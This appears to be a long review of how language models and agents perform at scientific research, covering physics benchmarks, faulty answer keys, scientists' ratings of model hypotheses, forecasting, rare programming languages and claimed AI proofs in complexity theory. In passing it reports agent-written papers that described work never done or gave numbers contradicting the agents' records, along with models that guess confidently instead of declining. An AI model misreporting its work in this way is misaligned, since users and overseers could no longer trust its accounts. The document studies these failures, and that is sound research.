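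One problem is to find the Page time of a certain black hole in four dimensions. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops rising. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are ill-behaved. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

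Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. When an answer would naturally be a formula, they gave values for the quantities in it and for some irrelevant ones, then asked for a number, so that they could grade without an LLM judge. They tested five agents, each a language model with software that lets it run programs and search the web. Every agent tried each problem once with web search and once without, and got no hints.

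| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's attempts cost an average of less than $3 per problem. In September 2026, before the set was complete, Raju reported that leading models solved about 60% of the problems. On the finished set, Astra at first appeared to solve almost 90%. When the team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions instead. The contributors checked and corrected their work and found that Astra's answers were right, which raised its score to 49. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers a day and that it finds something to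 comment on in nearly all of them.

The problem that no agent solved was to find an autonomous differential equation (one in which the rate of change depends only on the current state) that produces a given curve. Setting such a problem is much easier than solving it, because the setter can start with the equation and compute the curve. The intended solution also involves some play on the terms in the prompt, and Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes have slightly imprecise data and must bend some rules to find the physics behind it. Going from a result to an unknown rule resembles the kind of inference that Zahavy considers out of reach for language models, but one oddly worded problem is very little evidence for that view.

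Most agents' scores changed little without web search, although many problems depend on detailed formulas that the prompts didn't supply. One problem uses notation that a person couldn't understand without looking up the paper it comes from. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. So although the problems had no published answers, the models had plenty of relevant text to draw on. The high scores are good evidence that the best models can extend known methods to new cases, but little evidence of how well they handle subjects that few people have written about.

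In some of the mistakes, the agents gave a conventional answer by solving a familiar case instead of the slightly different one in the question. With web search, the Gemini and GLM agents used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional black hole. In another problem, Opus used starting data from a published paper even though the prompt specified different data, a mistake it didn't make without web search. Astra solved both problems with the same web access, so stronger models may be less prone to this error.

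Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an answer could have leaked to a developer. GLM scored better without web search largely because, with web search, it made a single sign error that spoiled its answers to a set of linked problems.

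People had also already judged all 50 problems worth solving and computed definite answers to them. Physicists usually have to find such a problem first. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents aren't good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one of equal interest, and the new problems they suggest focus on details that people find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions. Raju doesn't plan a second version of the test, because he thinks this one has reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

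### Wrong answers in the answer keys

Faulty reference solutions have also lowered models' scores on published tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six widely used benchmarks. Of 250 answers marked wrong, the model had made a physics error in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Most of the others were marked wrong because of incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. After the reviewers corrected or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark.

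The largest change was on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that the model scored 32% before the review. Afterwards, it solved 51 of the 54 remaining problems at least once in four attempts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the rise may come from allowing four attempts and dropping questions. Reviewing answers marked wrong is also better at finding mistakes that lowered a model's score than mistakes that raised it. Even so, a low score on a physics benchmark is poor evidence of a limit on a model's ability unless experts have checked the answer key.

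### Research without a known result

Models score much lower on questions that nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because the decisive steps of a solution would be fairly easy to check. Each problem comes with background and a summary of earlier progress. Four language models judge the proposed solutions. They judged that GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems, compared with 5.5% to 6.7% for large open models and 2.4% to 3.7% for smaller, faster ones.

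The problems differ in difficulty as well as in whether an answer is known, so the drop from 98% to 14% can't be attributed to the lack of a known answer alone. Raju's contributors kept their important open problems for publication. If the solutions are right, a score of 14% means settling 11 or 12 questions that the literature had left open, which would be impressive. But the judges are language models working without reference solutions, and such judges can accept faulty arguments.

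*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) judged papers written by AI agents against scientists' requirements instead of a known answer. Scientists at US national laboratories each chose one of their papers, described a follow-up study that nobody had published and listed conditions it had to meet. The fields included plasma physics, quantum computing and computational chemistry. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, which is a strict standard. More worryingly, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

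*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes another method, the shadow evaluation. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The researchers state their conclusion in the title of their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a very small sample, but Sous also describes agents that lose track of established work during a research project and struggle to find a useful next step. That may be a different weakness from a preference for conventional answers, since an agent can fail to finish either a conventional or an unconventional project.

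### Uneven results across the sciences

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wider range of subjects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects, divided them into 43 kinds of task and collected 1,125 questions. They adapted many questions from open datasets, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

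GPT-5 scored 0.85 (about 41 of 48 questions right) on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients, but only 0.23 (about seven of 31) on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so these scores don't show the limits of models in late 2026.

The low NMR score also depends on how the experimenters set the task. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several reasoning models, tested months before Song and colleagues published their results, solved 73% to 94% of one set of NMR problems. The prompts gave the molecular formula along with the spectra. On a harder set that used two-dimensional spectra, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of 50. Differences in the molecules and in the information supplied could therefore account for much of the gap.

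Models' scores on separate questions didn't always match their success in a whole project. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis questions but often proposed invalid molecules or reactions when it had to plan a synthesis of several steps. The older GPT-4o did better at this planning. The models were also poor at predicting the properties of transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet in a search through 1.37 million of these complexes, three models found the one with the highest polarisability within 100 suggestions. A fast program evaluated each round of suggestions, and the models made up for their weak knowledge by using the results to choose the next ones.

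Song and colleagues also found that the best models from four companies tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of them was above 0.8. All four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. Song and colleagues think similar training data is a plausible cause. If so, getting the same answer from several companies' models is weaker confirmation than it seems. However, models will also appear to share a mistake if they are all right and the answer key is wrong, as the physics reviews found in other tests.

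### Forecasting scientific advances

Scientists choosing a research project have to judge what is likely to work before anybody knows. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests this ability with 4,760 papers and benchmark results from January 2024 to March 2026. The six models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Some models' training ended after some of this work had appeared, so the researchers also compared results before and after each model's cut-off.

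When the models predicted whether a result would be achieved, their average accuracy was between 46.4% and 51.6% in every field, about the same as tossing a coin. They were better at choosing the method behind an advance from a list of candidates, with averages from 48.1% in chemistry to 65.4% in environmental science. When they proposed a method themselves, their average score was less than half the maximum even in biology, their best field. That score measures how closely a proposal matches what scientists went on to do. A different method might also have worked, so a low score doesn't show that the proposal was bad.

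The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. One question gave the best score on a test of computer use as of April 2026 and asked when a model would reach 83%. That happened in May, earlier than any of the models predicted. The late predictions could come from training text that describes slower progress, but the study didn't test this. On the yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, however, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer yes, while most of the others tended to answer no.

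Two comparisons in the study make the models look worse than the evidence justifies. Always predicting the average date of the events scored better on dates than any model did, but nobody could have known that average in advance. People also beat GPT-4o on questions about 100 advances in AI, scoring 73.0% against 52.5% on the yes-or-no questions. Many of the events had already happened when people made their forecasts, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the comparison doesn't show whether people forecast better than the newer models in the same study.

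### Little-used programming languages

The physics problems had new answers but drew on a large literature. Sharma and Chopra instead tested ordinary problems in programming languages in which little has been written. They gave five models 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to solve the same problems in five little-used languages, with the documentation in the prompt. The table gives the number of public repositories labelled with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub and the best score any model reached.

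| Language | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare usually broke the language's rules and wouldn't run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of its programs ran but gave the wrong output.

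Scarce text can't fully explain the scores, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. The scores also don't follow the amount of available code. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problems in Whitespace. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on different amounts of text in the same language.

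The strongest models later did well on the same benchmark. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems when it worked as a coding agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker models still did badly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 at 11.3%. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, the study behind these scores, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. They then tested and corrected those programs.

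When the experimenters prohibited this method, the agents' scores fell sharply. Giving weaker models a written description of the method didn't help much. Giving them Opus's Python tools for building such generators, but no solved problems, greatly improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, though not Haiku's. So 2026 models still did much worse when they wrote directly in a rare language, but the best could get around this by working in a language they knew well and checking the output.

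Few research subjects allow the same solution. A program can translate Python into Brainfuck exactly, and running the result in an interpreter shows within seconds whether it works. The grammar of a language with a few hundred speakers can't be translated exactly from a better-known one, and a researcher may have to ask a speaker to check each sentence. The microbiologist in the invented drought example has to grow, dry and count cells. Scarce text is therefore likely to do more harm in such subjects than in programming, but it doesn't explain some weaknesses, such as the low ratings that scientists give to models' hypotheses in social science.

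### The incentive to guess

The usual way of scoring tests gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know an answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even a 1% chance is better than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes declines to answer.

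Training on checkable problems can create the same incentive. It strongly reinforces lucky guesses, while answering "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. The model therefore becomes more likely to guess instead of declining to answer.

Penalizing wrong answers removes the incentive to guess when the chance of being right is low. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%. This works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and in the forecasting study, all six models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions.

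Models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Training a language model on text therefore doesn't inevitably make it guess often.

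The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, but only 24 of its 84 answers are wrong, about 29%. A model with a low rate may also know less than one with a higher rate, because the rate ignores correct answers.

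The test covers facts that somebody already knows, so its rates don't apply directly to open research questions, where the model can't recall the right answer from its training text and the user has no answer key to check a guess against. Models don't always produce an answer in this situation. In the physics test without web search, Astra wrongly dismissed two soluble problems as impossible. But many agent-written papers reported work that nobody had done, so a complete and confident account may describe a result that doesn't exist.

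## How scientists rate hypotheses written by models

When a model proposes an untested explanation, there is no known answer to check it against, but scientists who work on the question can judge whether it looks new, whether an experiment could test it and how likely it is to be true. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues collected such judgments on a large scale. They gave language models the puzzles behind recent papers and asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate the models' hypotheses.

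### Asking authors about their own puzzles

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. All were from after 2023 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry or social science. They avoided the arXiv server, partly because developers often include its papers in training text. They also compared 8,000 of the preprints with part of a public collection of training text. Only four paragraphs matched, all of them stock phrases.

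A language model extracted the authors' hypotheses from each paper and turned the introduction into a short factual background that ended with the paper's question. To avoid giving away the authors' answer, the researchers discarded every background that contained a sentence too close in meaning to the authors' hypotheses. They set the limit by having a model paraphrase each of 1,000 hypotheses in 20 ways and measuring how close in meaning the paraphrases were to the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, 95% of the paraphrases scored above 0.82, so the researchers used 0.82 as the limit.

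Two graduate students then read 300 of the remaining backgrounds. One found no hint of the answer in 92% of them, and the other found none in 82%. Nearly all the backgrounds they flagged contained a question about how to achieve something, such as clearing dormant tumour cells after chemotherapy. Such a question reveals the effect the authors hoped for but not how they proposed to achieve it.

For each paper, 26 models proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The authors received five of these, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how willing they would be to pursue it. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

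The raters knew the hypotheses came from AI, and they rated none written by people, so their scores can't show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than human ones. The models were also old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the strongest. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, warn against treating a weakness measured in one model as a limit on later models.

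### Predictions of no effect

When Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses (predictions that an expected effect is absent), they left out the formal "no difference" statement that accompanies every statistical test. One puzzle in the survey asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. In the paper behind the puzzle, the researchers predicted that changing the feeds for six months would make no difference, reasoning that hostility between parties is rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones.

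Authors proposed at least one null hypothesis in about 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, authors proposed null hypotheses for 103. Llama 3.1 8B, the highest of the 18 models tested on that sample, did so for 33, GPT-4.1 for six and o1 for one. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference. When the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, there was a 90.6% chance that none of the models had.

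The gap is large in relative terms, but few hypotheses predict the absence of an effect. A model that never predicted one would still match the authors in this respect on 99% of papers. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the prompt asked the models for "publishable" hypotheses and journals seldom publish null results. The authors' hypotheses also came from finished papers, so some authors may have found no effect first and then presented it as a prediction.

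If post-training were the main reason assistants propose few null hypotheses, the base models they are made from should propose many more. Bao and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer null hypotheses afterwards and Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in OLMo 3's answers to other questions, so it can apparently make a model's answers much more uniform without making the model propose fewer null hypotheses.

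This weakens the case that preference training is responsible, but doesn't rule it out. Two of the three models changed in the expected direction, and null hypotheses are so rare that a difference of 3% may amount to one or two responses. The test also compared models before and after all of post-training, so even if all three had changed in that direction, it wouldn't have shown whether preference training or supervised fine-tuning was the cause.

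Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. Researchers seldom publish predictions of no effect, and much of what they know about failed approaches stays in notebooks and conversations. But a model that matched the published record would propose null hypotheses about as often as authors do, and models propose them less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models may retain rare kinds of knowledge especially poorly, or may tend to tell users what they want to hear, but leave both explanations open.

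### How varied the hypotheses were

The non-reasoning models proposed hypotheses that resembled one another's, while reasoning models covered a wider range. On one measure, the spread of hypotheses was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning models and human authors. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

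This seems to conflict with the experiments on Olmo 3, where the reasoning version's answers were nearly as uniform as those of the version that replies directly. But Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to the same prompt from one model, whereas in the survey each model answered each puzzle once. A model could give varied answers across thousands of puzzles and still repeat itself when asked about one of them again. Each puzzle also had only one team of authors, so the survey doesn't measure how much other scientists would have disagreed with that team.

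### Which ideas scientists wanted to pursue

To find out what made scientists willing to pursue an idea, Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings of the five hypotheses with one another, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. An extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. It therefore took about two and a half extra points of novelty to offset the loss of one point of probability.

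Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own papers, even after the researchers adjusted for the other ratings. When this similarity rose by 0.1, willingness rose by 0.13 points, about as much as for an extra point of novelty. The paper describes similarity as the strongest single factor, but that ranking depends on the units. With two other measures of similarity, the coefficient was about half as large with one and six times as large with the other.

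Scientists who were cited more often were less willing to pursue the models' ideas, although they didn't rate the ideas significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Something else must explain their reluctance, such as their attitude to AI or their commitment to existing projects. Scientists who had used or studied AI more in their earlier papers were no more willing than others to pursue the ideas.

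A reward model trained on scientists' willingness to pursue ideas would learn these preferences and score probable and familiar ideas higher. Preference training would then make a model propose such ideas more often. Replacing paid raters with working scientists could therefore still produce a model that favours convention.

The scientists may have had reasons other than typicality bias for their choices. Someone with a year of funding has good reason to choose a hypothesis that is likely to be true, or one that suits the laboratory's equipment. However, according to the survey's instructions to raters, a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". A true but counterintuitive idea could therefore get a low score for probability, and the data can't show whether the scientists preferred ideas that were likely to be true or ideas that sounded right.

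Developers could reduce the problem by collecting separate ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, as this survey did, and giving novelty more weight than scientists do. The right weight would depend on the use. A laboratory that can cheaply test hundreds of ideas can include more improbable ones than a team planning a single clinical trial.

### Trends in 39 million papers

If scientists choose familiar suggestions from models that rarely predict that an effect is absent, published papers might report absent effects less often. Bao and colleagues looked for this change in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, published from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no statement that an effect or difference was absent. This share had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT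 in November 2022. The rise was steeper in medicine, where more papers use or discuss AI.

They also measured how far apart the papers in each field were in meaning. In medicine, the spread grew briefly after 2022 and then shrank. The researchers suggest that the spread can shrink even if reasoning models offer varied hypotheses, because scientists may keep picking the probable and familiar ones.

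This is weak evidence that language models caused either change. The analysis doesn't identify which authors used a model, and medical research was also changing as the pandemic receded. Most abstracts report results, and two people who read a sample of them couldn't reliably tell whether a null statement had begun as a prediction. AI may also have led researchers towards larger datasets, in which even small effects are statistically significant. Language polishing by models seems unlikely to have changed the share of null statements, because that share stayed the same when Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

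The paper also includes a simulation in which a field learns most when it uses AI moderately. Bao and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than evidence, because they assumed that AI makes different studies' errors more alike and hides more null results.

### Low ratings in social science

Social scientists rated the models' hypotheses lower on novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field did. One possible reason is that the models were trained on less social science. Bao and colleagues checked how many short word sequences from the puzzles also appeared in a sample of training text. The sample contained 71% of the three-word sequences from social science, compared with 66% from biology, 65% from chemistry and 72% from medicine, so the social science wording was not unusually rare. But social scientists use more everyday language than chemists do, so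 their wording may be common in training text even if little of their research is included.

Ratings for probability were also lowest in social science, which suggests that the models' hypotheses were not simply too obvious. People already understand a good deal about human behaviour, so social scientists may mainly publish findings that go beyond common sense, while models propose obvious hypotheses based on the common sense they absorbed from ordinary text. But raters would then be expected to consider those hypotheses likely to be true.

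The researchers favour a third explanation, that social scientists work with several competing theories and often have no agreed answer for a model to reproduce. A hypothesis that makes sense to an economist may seem wrong to a sociologist. The researchers cite an analysis of four million articles, which found that authors expressed disagreement most often in the social sciences and humanities, but they didn't test whether this disagreement caused the low ratings. Social scientists may also be harsher raters. Ratings of human-written hypotheses in every field would have helped to settle this.

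### Language models as judges

Bao and colleagues also had three LLM judges rate the same hypotheses as the scientists. The correlation between the judges' scores and the scientists' was never above 0.35. The judges gave most ideas a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores where appropriate barely changed this. When the judges had to choose the better of two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of cases, but their choices changed when the researchers swapped the order or reworded the question.

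The judges also scored the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors'. On 5,000 puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the authors' 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. The judges may be biased towards text written by models, but the models' ideas may really have been more novel, since the prompt told them to be creative. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of a different weakness, which is that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts.

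A reward model trained on the scientists' own ratings was tested on pairs of biology hypotheses outside its training data. It predicted which one a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, while leading general-purpose reward models were correct about half the time. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though the reward model had the advantage of access to the scientist's own hypotheses.

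The scientists' novelty ratings had little or no relation to how improbable the hypotheses were under base models. A statistically conventional idea can still seem new to an expert. So evidence that training favours probable text doesn't by itself show that experts will find the resulting ideas less original.

### Ratings before and after a project

Two earlier studies compared models' ideas with people's. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review people's and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the seven topics included bias, coding and factual accuracy, according to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of ten for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, according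 to the blog post *The Novelty Problem*. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the larger system that helped the model. The system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The result is good evidence that such a system could produce ideas that experts found novel, but a researcher who asked the same model for a single idea might have received a worse one.

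For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours doing so. Reviewers then rated the finished projects, and the table shows how these scores differed from those of the original ideas.

| Rating | Change for model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
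| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas lost their advantage once people tried them. Reviewers had first rated their expected effectiveness at 6.00, compared with 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After the projects were carried out, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers had clearly been too optimistic about the model's ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the study ruled out changes made by the people carrying out the projects as the explanation. Reviewers had to guess whether a proposal would work, but they could see the results of a finished project.

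Reviewers also lowered their novelty ratings, although carrying out an idea doesn't change what other people have published. A detailed write-up may have made it easier to see how much the project resembled earlier work. The first ratings may therefore have partly reflected how new the proposal sounded.

Ratings of untried ideas are good evidence of what scientists would choose to work on, and an expert may recognise an idea already published or an experiment that can't be done. A rating of how likely an idea is to be true is only a forecast, and Bao and colleagues didn't check their ratings against experiments. Ratings are least informative about ideas that contradict what the experts believe, so a low average score doesn't show that a model has produced nothing worth testing.

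### Theories tested against data

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and also checked predictions against data in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models which features of an academic paper predict that it discusses racial or gender inequality. The 13 possible features included the paper's discipline and the estimated share of women among its authors. Each contributor chose the five most important features and the three most important pairs of features, predicted whether each made such a discussion more or less likely, and wrote a theory to explain the choices.

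The researchers found the actual patterns by statistically analysing tens of thousands of papers. In the five-feature task, a contributor gained 0.2 for each correct feature with the right direction and lost 0.2 for each correct feature with the wrong direction. The models and the people averaged almost the same score for racial inequality (0.42 and 0.41), and the models scored slightly higher for gender inequality (0.62 and 0.58). The models did much better than the people on combinations of features that predict discussion of racial inequality (0.40 and 0.13), but neither group did better than chance on the combinations for gender.

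When Li and colleagues averaged the predictions within each group, the human score improved more than the model score. On the five features for racial inequality, the combined human prediction scored 0.58 and the combined model prediction 0.48. The human advantage on single features remained when the groups were the same size. People's predictions differed more, so their errors cancelled out more often. Their theories also varied more, and the average distance in meaning between two people's explanations was about 2.2 times that between two models'. Because the people and models all answered the same questions, these results are better evidence than the survey of authors for judging how much variety a field might lose by consulting models instead of colleagues.

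The models' theories got higher quality ratings than people's. Two senior academics rated some of the theories and an LLM judge rated all of them, without knowing who had written each. The models' theories were more elaborate, typically with about seven causal links and five unobserved factors, compared with five and two in people's theories. The LLM judge tended to give higher ratings to theories with more causal links, but those theories did not make more accurate predictions. The academics' ratings closely matched the judge's, so the academics may have rewarded elaboration too.

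After seeing the actual patterns, the models rewrote their theories more than people did. People made larger changes when their predictions had been more wrong, but the models did not. A rewritten explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has detected a mistake.

This was a single project, and the task may have suited the models, which had probably read many papers of the kind they were asked about. The patterns were also correlations, so a theory could be valuable without predicting them. Even so, the data revealed an assumption that people and models shared. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors that it would discuss racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 contributors chose it. The share of Asian authors was among the strongest predictors for gender inequality, but only six chose it. Most contributors expected authors' race to predict whether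 a paper discussed racial inequality and their gender to predict whether it discussed gender inequality, and a panel drawn from the same scientists would probably have found that reasonable.

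## Open problems solved in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to tell whether a model has produced something new and correct, because a program can check a proof line by line, whereas scientists' ratings of a hypothesis are opinions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades.

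Over the next seven weeks, even better-known problems were solved. These results are strong evidence that a model trained on text can produce new knowledge. The problems differ in how much of the work people did and in whether the ideas in the proof were new.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has the value named. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, or about a million billion for 50 variables.

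Better algorithms for 3-SAT reduce the exponent in the running time from n to some fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

OpenAI's model found an algorithm with no such floor, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters much less, its running time is

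2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C × log log n / √(log n), which approaches zero as n grows. Whatever value of c a defender of the hypothesis picks, the fraction eventually falls below it.

But it falls very slowly. With C left out and logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the running time above stops trying every assignment only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions), which no computer could store. The result therefore has no practical use so far, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the standard software for such puzzles.

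Its importance is theoretical, because researchers had used ETH and a stronger version, SETH, to argue that many other problems are hard. SETH is the hypothesis that, for puzzles whose conditions may name more than three variables, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as the conditions get longer.

One of these arguments splits the variables into two halves and lists every assignment of each half, giving two lists of N = 2^(n/2) entries. Each entry becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every condition that the half-assignment fails to meet. Two half-assignments together solve the puzzle exactly when their rows never have a one in the same position. Comparing every pair of rows takes about N² = 2ⁿ steps. A method that needed only N^1.8 steps would solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.9n) steps, which SETH ruled out for long conditions, so researchers concluded that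 no such method exists.

Since SETH implies ETH, both are now false, and this reason for the conclusion no longer holds. Fortnow points out that the conclusion may still be true. The new algorithm also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If n cities became n² variables, for example, even a small fraction of n² in the exponent would exceed n once n is large enough.

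Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to its provenance statement, an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or about ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI also used an internal model. Claude models are general-purpose, but Anthropic doesn't say in the statement whether this version had extra training in mathematics.

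Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. The argument was therefore simple enough for people to follow once they knew it existed.

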